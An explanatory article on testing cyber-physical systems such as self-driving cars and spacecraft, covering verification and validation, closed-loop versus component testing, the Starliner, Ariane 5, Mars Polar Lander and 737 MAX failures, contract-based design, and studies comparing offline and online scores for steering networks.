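# Testing Autonomous Systems Together With Their Environment: Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems and What It Offers for AI Agents

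## What is a cyber-physical system, and what does it mean to validate one?

A cyber-physical system combines software, sensors and actuators with a physical process in a feedback loop. Examples include self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, power grids and implanted heart pumps. The sensors measure the physical process, which engineers call the plant. The software computes a response, and actuators such as brakes, motors and valves carry it out. The sensors then measure the resulting change in the plant, so the software's next input depends partly on its last output. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, bases the definition on this mutual influence between physical processes and computations. A payroll program has no such loop, because printing one payslip does not change the next line of the file it reads.

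Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical systems" around 2006, but the idea is older. Lee traces it to "cybernetics", a name the mathematician Norbert Wiener made from the Greek word for a helmsman. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on guns that aimed and fired at aircraft automatically. Analog circuits and mechanical parts did the calculating, but the principles were close to those of computer-based control today. A helmsman turns the wheel, watches the bow swing and corrects. An AI agent that changes files and later reads them back follows a similar loop, entirely in software.

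### A car that brakes by itself

Automatic emergency braking is a cyber-physical system with a loop simple enough to trace in full. A camera or radar scans the road. Software called the obstacle detector processes each image and outputs either "nothing there" or the distance to an object in metres. If the object is too close, other software triggers the brakes, the car slows, and the next image comes from a new position. Twenty manufacturers now fit this technology to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

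Take a car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) and brakes at 8 m/s², which means that it loses 8 m/s of speed every second. It stops after 20/8 = 2.5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it covers 25 m. In general, for a speed v and a deceleration a:

stopping distance = v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

If the obstacle is 30 m away when the brakes take hold, the car stops with 5 m to spare. If it is 20 m away, the car hits it at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance, 100 m. These two speeds are close to the ones in a US rule that covers braking for pedestrians at up to 45 mph and for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Regulators have just proposed moving the deadline for carmakers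 to comply from 2029 to 2031.

Strictly, the 25 m describes a model of a car, one that assumes full braking from the first instant, a road that allows 8 m/s² all the way, and an obstacle that stays put. Lee complains that engineers often confuse the model with the thing it models, and argues that any definite statement about a system, including the statement that it is safe, is really about a model of it. Lee quotes the mathematician Solomon Golomb: "you will never strike oil by drilling through the map". Models are still useful, but someone has to check them against the real system, and much of the work of validation is doing so.

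### Verification and validation

Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether the system does what people need in real use. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, each requirement states what the product "shall" do, and verification is proof, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that the product complies with every requirement. Validation checks that the product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

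A requirement for the braking car might read: "The car shall stop short of a stationary vehicle in its lane when approaching at up to 20 m/s." A test team can verify that on a closed track with a foam dummy car. But if no requirement covers cyclists, the car can pass verification in full and still hit one. The car might also meet every requirement and stop for everything it should, but brake hard for shadows too, so that drivers don't want the automatic braking and switch it off.

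NASA warns that some systems complete verification and then fail at a critical point in validation, with consequences ranging from rework to cancellation of the project. The agency's main remedy is an early and careful "concept of operations", a description of how and where people will use the product. It also wants the eventual users to take part in validation where possible, and validation to start early, on models if nothing else exists yet, because problems found late cost more to fix. Validation requires the product's environment, real or simulated, which for a car includes the road, the weather and other drivers, while verification can sometimes be done with only the product and its documents.

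### The parts of a test

*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test as a subject, an environment, a task and an oracle. The subject is the system under test. The environment is, formally, everything else in the universe, but testers include only a small part of it. For ordinary software, that part is an operating system and some hardware, which engineers can reproduce almost perfectly. For a car, it includes the road surface, the light, other vehicles and people, and testers have to choose what to leave out. The boundary between subject and environment also depends on the purpose of the test. A car's brakes are part of the subject when testers evaluate the whole car, but part of the environment when they evaluate only the detector.

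The task is a sequence of actions, such as driving down a lane at 20 m/s towards a stopped car. The oracle is the rule that decides whether the run passed. Birchler and colleagues write it as a function that takes the expected and actual behaviour and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. This works well for a program that adds two numbers but badly for motion, because two runs of the same car may end 4.9 m and 5.2 m from the obstacle, and neither is the one right answer. The tester therefore has to choose a coarser rule, such as "the car touches nothing". A car that stops 5 cm short then passes just like one that stops 5 m short. A car that never moves also passes, which is one reason why a system needs more than one requirement.

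Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) make a related point about drones in *AutonomyLens*. A drone's flight software switches between modes such as take-off, cruise and landing, and a tester can check each switch as right or wrong. But gusts, sensor noise and lost satellite signals affect the flight continuously between switches, and a list of passes and fails doesn't capture those effects. Birchler and colleagues note that numerical safety measures do not always agree with people's sense of what is safe, and that there is not yet a fully automatic way to write oracles for cyber-physical systems.

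A scenario describes a situation over time, including the setting, the other actors and what they do. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) wrote each driving scenario as a list of 32 values for the road, the vehicle, the weather and the surroundings. Constraints ruled out unrealistic combinations, such as a car exceeding 20 km/h on a steep curved road. A simulator then turned the list into moving cars and pedestrians. Even if each value had only two settings, there would be more than four billion combinations before the constraints removed any.

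Nobody expects a system to handle every possible scenario, so its makers state an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend it to work, such as certain road types, weather and speeds. For the braking car, the domain might be paved roads, dry or wet but free of ice, at up to 20 m/s. If ice cut the braking to 2 m/s², the car would need 100 m to stop, but a collision there would fall outside the conditions the makers promised to handle. Validation includes checking whether the domain matches the roads on which people will actually drive the car.

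### Component tests and closed-loop tests

A component test examines one part on its own, with inputs the tester supplies. Integration tests examine parts joined together, and system tests cover the whole system. *Towards Comprehensive Legislative Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems Testing* (2024) describes these levels and adds that the physical side matters at each one, since the hardware may be too weak for its load or may have to run in cold or humid places.

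The difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests lies in what happens to the outputs. In an open-loop test the inputs are fixed, and nothing the system does changes what it receives next. In a closed-loop test the outputs act on the environment and so shape the later inputs. Ul Haq and colleagues call the two offline and online testing. They studied neural networks that take in images from a car's front camera and put out a steering angle. Offline, a network receives a recorded series of images, each with the angle that a human driver applied at that moment. Its score is the prediction error, for instance the mean absolute error:

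MAE = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / n

where θ is the driver's angle, θ̂ the network's, and n the number of images. Online, the network's angle turns a simulated car, the turned car produces the next image, and the tester watches for broken requirements, such as a collision.

Component tests are usually open-loop and system tests usually closed-loop, but they don't have to be. Engineers can replay a recorded drive through a car's complete software, which is an open-loop test of a whole system. They can also run a closed-loop test on a single component by simulating the rest of the car around it.

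A component test of the obstacle detector might use ten thousand labelled images, some with an obstacle and some without. The tester measures how often the detector is right and how far off its distance estimates are. The order of the images doesn't matter, and the test doesn't involve a moving car. The result, perhaps "99% of obstacles found", describes the detector's performance on those images.

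A closed-loop test of the same car starts it at 20 m/s with a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead. If the camera takes ten images a second, the car moves 2 m closer between images. Once the car brakes, it slows and its nose dips, which changes the images the camera takes next. The oracle checks whether the car stops before it reaches the vehicle, regardless of how many images the detector got right. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, so the brakes must be fully on while at least that much distance remains. Even if the detector missed the first twelve images and found the vehicle at 36 m, full braking from that point would stop the car 11 m short.

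Open-loop tests are quick and cheap, so they normally come first. A closed-loop test needs an environment that responds to the system, and testing on real roads is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Most closed-loop testing therefore relies on simulators. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes the range of set-ups, from those that use a mathematical model of the controller to those with the real hardware in the loop.

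### What developers do in practice

Zheng, Julien and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptions on the state of the art in verification and validation*, asked people in the field how they check such systems in practice. They invited 82 researchers who had published on real deployments to respond and received 25 answers, ten from people who called themselves developers. They also interviewed nine practitioners on four continents, whose projects included autonomous vehicles, a heart pump and a system that monitors bridges.

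In the survey, 91.3% of the researchers who answered (consistent with 21 of 23) agreed that the state of the art was to run the system live, watch it, tweak it and run it again. The interviews supported this. "Basically it is trial and error", one interviewee told Zheng and colleagues about testing robots. Nearly all of the survey's respondents used simulation, and all but one rejected the idea that it is enough on its own. Three in ten of the developers could not correctly define verification and validation.

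The percentage is a poor measure of how common live trial and error was, because few people answered and the question was about the field rather than their own work. The interviews are better evidence that it was common, since the interviewees described their own projects. Live trial and error can also miss bugs. Zheng and colleagues recall that a driverless car nearly had a collision in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, because of a bug that more than 300 miles of test driving had not revealed.

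*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent picture, based on 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker. Testing there looks much more systematic. They described scenarios drawn from real driving data, statistical methods for rare failures, and a move from static tests to closed-loop ones where the surrounding traffic reacts. Many of their scenarios are still recorded logs that they cannot freely alter. The two studies do not establish a trend, because a large carmaker has resources that a team building a hospital device may lack. Agrawal and colleagues, who work on drones, still find that the workflows linking requirements, simulations and logs "often remain ad hoc and poorly integrated".

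The carmaker's staff also listed twelve open questions about testing. Half of them concerned completeness, meaning how to argue that the tests have covered enough. There is little research to help them with this. Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers for work on the two questions the practitioners ranked highest and kept 17. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and one was about completeness.

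Both of those top questions are about end-to-end driving systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. These systems have no separate obstacle detector that a tester could check with labelled images. The practitioners also wanted to know how to adapt conventional methods such as unit testing to end-to-end systems.

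## Why can a system fail when each of its parts has passed its tests?

On 20 December 2019 Boeing launched an uncrewed test flight of Starliner, its capsule for carrying NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to reach the station about a day later, dock by itself and return to Earth. Its software had gone through what Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, later called "an abundance of testing", yet it contained two serious errors. One prevented the docking, and the other could have wrecked the capsule on the way down.

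### Starliner, December 2019

Starliner timed its manoeuvres by a mission clock, which it set by reading the time from its Atlas V rocket's computer. That reading was only correct during the last phase of the countdown, when the rocket sets the time of lift-off. The capsule's software lacked the requirement to wait for this phase, as Mulholland explained in The Space Review's *Starliner software setback*. So Starliner read the time hours before launch, and its clock ended up 11 hours ahead.

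The rocket flew well and released the capsule. Starliner was due to fire its engines about half an hour after lift-off to enter a stable orbit, but its clock was many hours ahead, so the software skipped the burn. Controllers in Houston tried to command it by hand but had trouble getting a radio link. By the time they succeeded, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. Managers cut the flight to two days.

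After the missed burn, engineers looked for other mistakes and found one while Starliner was still in orbit. Before re-entry the capsule splits in two. The crew module lands, and the service module, which holds most of the thrusters, steers itself away and burns up. The service module's controller therefore needs two "jet maps", tables that link commands to thrusters and valves. One is for the joined spacecraft and the other is for the service module alone, but the documents that defined the controller's interfaces listed only the first. With the wrong map, the service module might have bumped into the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Engineers sent up corrected software about three hours before landing, SpaceNews reported. A member of NASA's safety panel said the error had "the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure". Boeing called the likely result "unclear". Jim Chilton,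 a senior Boeing executive, admitted that the company would probably not have found the error without the clock problem.

The tests missed both errors because no single test covered the whole flight. Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which operates the Atlas V, had run joint simulations of the launch, but these stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. Boeing tested the later phases separately because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. For a test that begins in orbit, testers have to supply the starting state, including the clock setting. If they set the clock correctly, the engines fire on time. To expose the fault, a run had to carry the wrong clock setting over from the launch phase into the orbital one. Mulholland said that the joint simulation would have done so had it gone on "for a number of minutes longer".

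Testing missed the jet map error for another reason. When Boeing tested that part of the software, the controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters. Engineers used an emulator, a program that imitates the controller, and it didn't have the correct map either. During the flight, with the controller back in the laboratory, they re-ran the separation sequence on it and found the error.

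SpaceNews reported that a joint NASA and Boeing review team first listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors, then added 19 recommendations on the radio trouble. NASA's breakdown of the 80 items, reproduced in *CST-100 Update* (2020), lists 35 on processes and operations, 21 on testing and simulation, and 10 on requirements. Only seven concern the software itself, and the other seven cover hardware changes and the recording of lessons. One of the testing items is a full end-to-end run before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible.

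Starliner is an imperfect example of good parts failing together, because NASA described both faults as coding errors. The parts had passed their tests, but they were not correct. Still, neither error could be found by examining only the part that contained it. Finding the first required knowing when the rocket sets the clock that the code reads, and finding the second required knowing that the spacecraft separates in flight and so needs more than one jet map.

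### The crewed flight of 2024

Starliner's next serious trouble in orbit came from hardware. In June 2024, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were approaching the station when five of the service module's thrusters shut down, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked. NASA later sent it home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category.

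The report largely supports the suspicion that Boeing had qualified the thrusters under unrepresentative conditions. Qualification testing is meant to show that hardware works across the range of conditions it will face. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that heat in the thrusters "could exceed qualification limits", according to the passages quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigators wrote that NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". SpaceQ (2026) lists making qualification testing more representative of the mission as one of the report's lessons.

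It is less certain what exactly the ground tests left out. According to New Space Economy, a secondary source, engineers tested the thrusters in isolation and cooled them between runs to save time, but in flight, repeated firing and the larger engines nearby heated them. If so, each thruster passed its tests in cooler conditions than it faced in flight. That fits the most probable causes in the report, which are that some of the oxidiser vaporised and that Teflon seals in the valves deformed, both of which restrict the flow. But NASA refers only to "qualification gaps" and said in February that work on the technical root cause was continuing.

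Thrusters had already failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the investigations "often stopped at the proximate (direct) cause", in a letter reproduced by NASASpaceflight (2026). *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, from the NASA Office of Inspector General in June 2026, says that NASA was at first overconfident in Boeing, partly because the company was using components that had flown before. That month, the overheating of the thruster housings was still delaying the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). NASA and Boeing now aim to fly cargo in late December or January, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, NASA Eye Starliner Uncrewed Return To Flight In December* (2026).

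### Three older cases

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, was also lost, in June 1996, because its designers trusted a component that had flown before. They had reused the inertial reference system of the older Ariane 4, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number never got that high on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the conversion overflowed some 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The backup unit shut down, and the main unit, running the same software, followed a fraction of a second later. The rocket's computer then treated the main unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side,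 and the rocket broke up.

Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers did run closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but they simulated the unit too, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. The board pointed out that a component test could have found the fault if the supplier had fed the unit simulated signals for the new trajectory.

The Mars Polar Lander case is about order. NASA lost contact with the probe in December 1999, just before its descent, and never heard from it again, so the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory could only name a most probable cause. The lander had three legs, with sensors to detect the ground so that the software could switch off the engines at touchdown. The legs unfolded about 1,500 m up, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software stored that signal. At 40 m, where it began to act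 on the sensors, it would have found touchdown already recorded and cut the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 m/s, and gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s

instead of the planned 2.4 m/s.

Tests of the legs had shown the false signals, and tests of the software had shown that it shut the engines down when the sensors reported ground. The software's requirements didn't mention the false signals, so the programmers had no particular reason to clear the memory. One system test included unfolding the legs, but the sensors were wired wrongly. After correcting the wiring, the team repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the unfolding.

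The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the untested assumption that pilots would recognise any unwanted movement and counter it promptly. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified.

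Boeing had tested its assumptions about pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests reproduced only the nose-down movement and not the sensor fault behind it. A false sensor reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the accidents had to make sense of all this at once, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators noted that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines at the time. If the system under test is the aircraft with its automatic controls, the pilots are part of its environment, and Boeing had tested their reactions to an easier problem than the one the crews in the accidents faced.

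### The general argument

These cases support an argument with three premises:

1. Whether a cyber-physical system is safe depends on how its parts affect one another, the plant and the people around it.
2. How they do so depends on conditions that each part's designers assumed, such as when a clock is correct, how hot a valve gets or how quickly a pilot reacts.
3. A component test takes those assumptions as given, because the tester supplies the inputs and chooses them in the light of the same assumptions.

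Passing every component test therefore does not establish that the system is safe. Each pass is evidence that a part behaves well if the test's assumptions hold, but the tests do not check those assumptions.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because testers can choose inputs outside the designers' assumptions, and good testers do. The Lions board described one such component test for Ariane 5. But someone has to think of such a test, whereas in a test of the joined system the other parts supply the inputs, including ones nobody thought of. Investigators write case histories only after failures, so these can't show how often a component scores well while the system performs badly. Measuring that requires experiments that score the same component both alone and in the loop.

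Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made the best-known version of this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She distinguishes accidents caused by the failure of a component from accidents caused by interactions among components, in which every part may do exactly what its specification requires. The loss of Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples of the second kind. She concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. A valve that always opens on command is reliable, but it is dangerous if the command comes at the wrong time. A car that often won't start is unreliable, but it harms nobody while it is parked.

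Each of these accidents arguably did involve a bad component, because the software's specification was flawed. This fits Leveson's view that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements. But seeing the flaw requires knowledge of the other parts. The lander's touchdown code, for example, was wrong only because of how the legs behaved.

Her remedy is to treat safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the controllers in a system, human or automatic, fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. She built a hazard analysis on this idea, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps. First, analysts name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what and what feedback comes back. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what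 could cause each unsafe command.

For the car that brakes by itself at 20 m/s, the main command is "apply full brakes", and the third step asks four questions about it:

| How the command can be unsafe | In the braking car |
|---|---|
| It does not come | A stopped vehicle is 25 m ahead and the brakes stay off |
| It comes when it should not | The road is clear and a lorry is close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The brakes take hold with 15 m left |
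| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the car is still moving |

In the last row's example, the car's nose dips under braking. If the dip makes the detector lose the obstacle, the software releases the brakes, the nose rises, the detector finds the obstacle again and braking restarts. The car loses distance each time this happens, even though no part has broken. An analyst can work this out with pencil and paper, then hand the scenario to whoever runs the closed-loop tests.

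STPA does not give probabilities, so engineers who must show that a risk lies below some limit need other evidence as well. Leveson regards this omission as honest, because she doubts that anyone can assign a meaningful probability to a design error. STPA's results also depend on how well the analysts know the system, and the method does not prove that their list is complete.

### Contracts between parts

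The best reply to the general argument is a theorem from computer science that verified parts can add up to a verified whole. The method is called assume-guarantee reasoning, or contract-based design. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published an early form of it in 1981, for networks of communicating programs, and Albert Benveniste and colleagues give a general theory in *Contracts for System Design* (2018).

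A contract is a pair (A, G). A is what the part may assume about its surroundings, and G is what it guarantees in return. A part satisfies its contract if G holds in every environment where A holds. Suppose there are two parts, with contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), in an environment about which engineers know E. They want the whole to have the property S. They need to show three things:

- E and G₂ together imply A₁
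- E and G₁ together imply A₂
- G₁ and G₂ together imply S

S then holds wherever E holds, provided a condition about loops, described below, is met. We can know this without running the two parts together.

The braking car needs three such contracts. Let E be an approach at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, in daylight, on a road without ice. The detector guarantees to report the vehicle by the time it is 40 m away. The control software guarantees full braking within 0.5 seconds of a report, during which the car covers at most 10 m. The brakes guarantee the 8 m/s² that stops the car in 25 m. So the margin is

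40 − 10 − 25 = 5 m

The carmaker can now verify each part on its own. It can also buy a different detector, check that it meets the 40 m guarantee under the same assumptions, and leave the other parts unchanged. Without contracts, any change to a part might require retesting the whole system.

The condition about loops matters because contracts in a feedback loop can be circular. Suppose the detector's guarantee assumes that the nose dips by less than 2 degrees. The brakes can guarantee that only if the braking command is steady, which requires the detector to keep reporting the obstacle. Each guarantee then depends on the other, and such circular reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Engineers usually fix this with induction over time. They show that both guarantees hold at the first image, when the car is level, and that each guarantee holds at image n if the other held up to image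 n − 1. Neither guarantee can then be the first to fail, so both hold throughout.

This reply accepts that each component result is conditional and turns the conditions into a written list that engineers must show are met. It does not refute the three premises, but it helps, because in all the cases above the fatal assumption was missing from the documents that mattered or had gone unchallenged. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997) that a written limit on the horizontal-velocity number would have shown Ariane 5's engineers what to check. Ken Garlington, an engineer who worked on flight-control software, objected that a written limit helps only if somebody compares it with the new trajectory or runs a test on that trajectory, and the Ariane team had done neither.

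### What contracts leave to be tested

The proof for the braking car takes E as given. It does not show that the road has no ice, or that the object ahead is a kind of vehicle the detector was built to find. Where E includes people, as with the 737 MAX, engineers have to find out what those people actually do. Engineers can measure some of E without the system, by recording road friction or traffic. But other drivers and pilots respond to what the system does, so engineers can observe their responses only by testing the system with them, or with a good model of them.

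A proof or a thorough test may establish that a real piece of control software meets its guarantee. This is harder for a detector based on a neural network, because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a cyclist. Its guarantee becomes a statistical claim about images like those in the test set, so the 5 m from the subtraction above is no longer certain.

Contracts also cover only the effects that someone has listed. An interface document for a thruster might specify commands, voltages and propellant pressure but omit heat from a neighboring engine, which reaches the thruster anyway. Similarly, the jolt from the Mars lander's legs reached the touchdown sensors through the structure of the spacecraft. Robotaxis on public streets encounter unlisted effects too. An end-to-end run on real hardware includes such effects even if nobody has thought of them, which is the main reason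 to keep doing these runs even when every contract is satisfied.

But they do so only to the extent that the set-up is real. The Ariane engineers' closed loop included a simulated unit, and Boeing's emulator contained the same mistake as the software it was supposed to test. After the 2019 flight, Mulholland said that Boeing would specify exactly which hardware had to be in the laboratory for each future test, and would run the software from launch through docking and from undocking to landing.

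## How well do component test scores predict behaviour in the loop?

Researchers test the same component twice to find out how often it scores well while the whole system performs badly. Most of these experiments use neural networks that steer cars. Researchers first score the network alone on recorded data, then let it drive and judge the driving. The usual offline score, the average error in the steering angle, only weakly predicts whether the car stays on the road. Some newer offline scores do better, but none is good enough to replace the driving test.

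### How a small error grows

Suppose a network steers a car at 20 m/s and points it 1° too far to the right. In one second the car drifts 20 × sin 1° ≈ 0.35 m sideways. In an open-loop test this drift never happens, because the next image comes from a recording in which a human kept the car in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test the next image comes from a car that is slightly off-centre and askew. A network that learned from a careful driver has seen few such images, so its next error is likely to be larger, and that error moves the car further from the centre.

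Feedback can also help. If the training data included recoveries from the edge of the lane, the network may steer back after drifting. An offline score on ordinary driving doesn't measure this ability.

Two networks can also have the same average error but different patterns of error. If one errs by 1° alternately to the left and right, and the other always errs by 1° to the right, both have a mean absolute error of 1°. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that the first pattern may only make the car weave a little, while a steady bias in one direction ends in a crash.

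Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the accumulation can get. In imitation learning, software learns to copy an expert's actions. Let a drive last T steps, and let ε be the average probability per step that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert gets into. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then

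cost of the learner's drive ≤ cost of the expert's drive + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations the expert also meets, so the measured error rate ε applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the drive is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, nothing is known about the learner's behaviour, so the bound includes the maximum penalty of 1 for every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

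Take a camera with ten images a second and a network that gets one image in a thousand wrong, so ε = 0.001:

| Length of drive | Steps (T) | Expected bad steps if mistakes had no after-effects (Tε) | Most that the bound allows (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

In the last row the bound allows every step to be bad, so it no longer tells us anything.

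This worst case assumes that one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive. If the car always gets back on course within ten steps, the ten-second drive has at most about 10 × 0.1 = 1 extra bad step instead of ten. The bound also counts any departure from the expert's action as a mistake, so someone has to decide how large a difference in steering angle matters. Experiments are needed to find how far apart the two scores usually are, because the bound gives only the largest possible gap.

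The theory suggests a remedy, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) developed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner drives, the expert labels the resulting situations with the right action, and the learner trains on those examples too. Its error rate then reflects how often it errs in situations that its own driving produces.

### Three steering networks, tested both ways

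Ul Haq and colleagues took their three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public contest run by the online school Udacity. The networks had mean absolute errors of only about 0.9° to 1.4° on the contest's real test images. The researchers checked that the errors were roughly similar on simulated images, then did the rest of the work in a commercial simulator.

The researchers generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of settings for the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings. For the offline test, the simulator drove the car along each road and recorded images with the correct steering angles, and the researchers computed the network's mean absolute error on those images. For the online test, the network steered, and they measured the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

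To compare an angle with a distance, they needed matching limits. They treated a departure of up to about one metre as safe, and assumed a speed of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and 2.7 seconds for the drift. A car that points 2.5° off course for that long moves sideways by

8.33 × 2.7 × sin 2.5° ≈ 1 m

so an average error of 2.5° or more counted as an offline failure. The results were:

| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both |
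|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Across the three networks, the car strayed too far in 224 of 270 runs, and the offline test missed 150 of those violations, or two thirds. In one scenario the network's error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane.

Conversely, large offline errors almost always went with violations. Of 76 offline failures, 74 (97%) were also online failures. Ul Haq and colleagues write "always", but the table has two exceptions, both just past the 2.5° limit and on roads so short that the car had no time to drift further. Since 83% of all runs ended in a violation, the 97% is weaker evidence than it seems. A passed offline test was even less informative, as 77% of the runs that passed offline still ended in a violation.

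These networks failed very often, perhaps because the scenarios included snow, rain and fog, while the contest's test images showed only sunny weather. A better network would have fewer violations to miss, so the percentages might be quite different.

Even a poor offline test would save money if testers knew when to trust it. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which offline and online tests agree. One algorithm picked out the scenario settings that mattered most, and another turned these into rules, such as "if the road is curved, the tests disagree". They then ran more scenarios until they knew each rule's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. The study used more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation.

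No rule predicted agreement between offline and online tests with more than 71% accuracy. The most accurate rule was for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. The rules didn't carry over between networks. On curved roads, Autumn's two tests disagreed 95% of the time, while Chauffeur's agreed slightly more often than not, because Chauffeur handled curves badly in both. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that offline results could not reduce online testing. They made an exception for a network that only warns the driver, since its outputs don't steer the car and its errors can't accumulate.

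### Accumulation or averaging?

Ul Haq and colleagues attributed the missed violations to accumulated errors. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, proposed another explanation. If a network steers well for a minute and badly for the last three seconds, its average error over the whole run will be small, even though the car leaves the road. The offline images also came from the simulator's drive, so they did not include the views the network received as it went off course.

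Researchers repeated the original two-network version of the experiment, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They retrained the two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, for this track and made them fail by corrupting the camera images, for example with artificial fog or blur. When they averaged the error over the whole run, as in the original study, the offline score missed 20 of 36 simulated failures. When they used only the three seconds before the car left the road, and took the correct steering angle from the most similar-looking training image, it missed 2 of 36. Across failures and normal driving together, offline and online tests agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in simulation, and in 83% and 86% on the physical car.

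This is good evidence that averaging hides errors, but much weaker evidence that offline tests predict failures, because the three seconds came from a closed-loop run that had already failed. A tester with only a recorded drive wouldn't have those images or know which seconds to examine. Corrupted images may also make the offline score look more predictive, since they can cause large errors directly, without gradual drift.

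The physical car also provided counterexamples to the claim that large offline errors always lead to violations. In 9 of 36 stretches of normal driving, the error was above the limit but the car stayed on the track. In one bend, the human had steered about 10° to the right, while the network steered the full 16° and got round safely. This difference in driving style counted as an error in the offline score.

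### Better offline scores

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues compared offline scores with driving, using many more networks than Ul Haq and colleagues did later. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, a free driving simulator, on between 12 minutes and 80 hours of driving, then tested each on 25 trips through a simulated town. They calculated the correlation between the networks' offline error and their share of successful trips. A correlation coefficient is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when they lie exactly on a straight line. All the coefficients below omit the sign.

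The correlation between success and mean squared error on images from a forward-facing camera was only 0.39, so the offline score accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most of its trips. A plot of the first network's steering shows a large, brief error in a turn, which would have little effect on an average.

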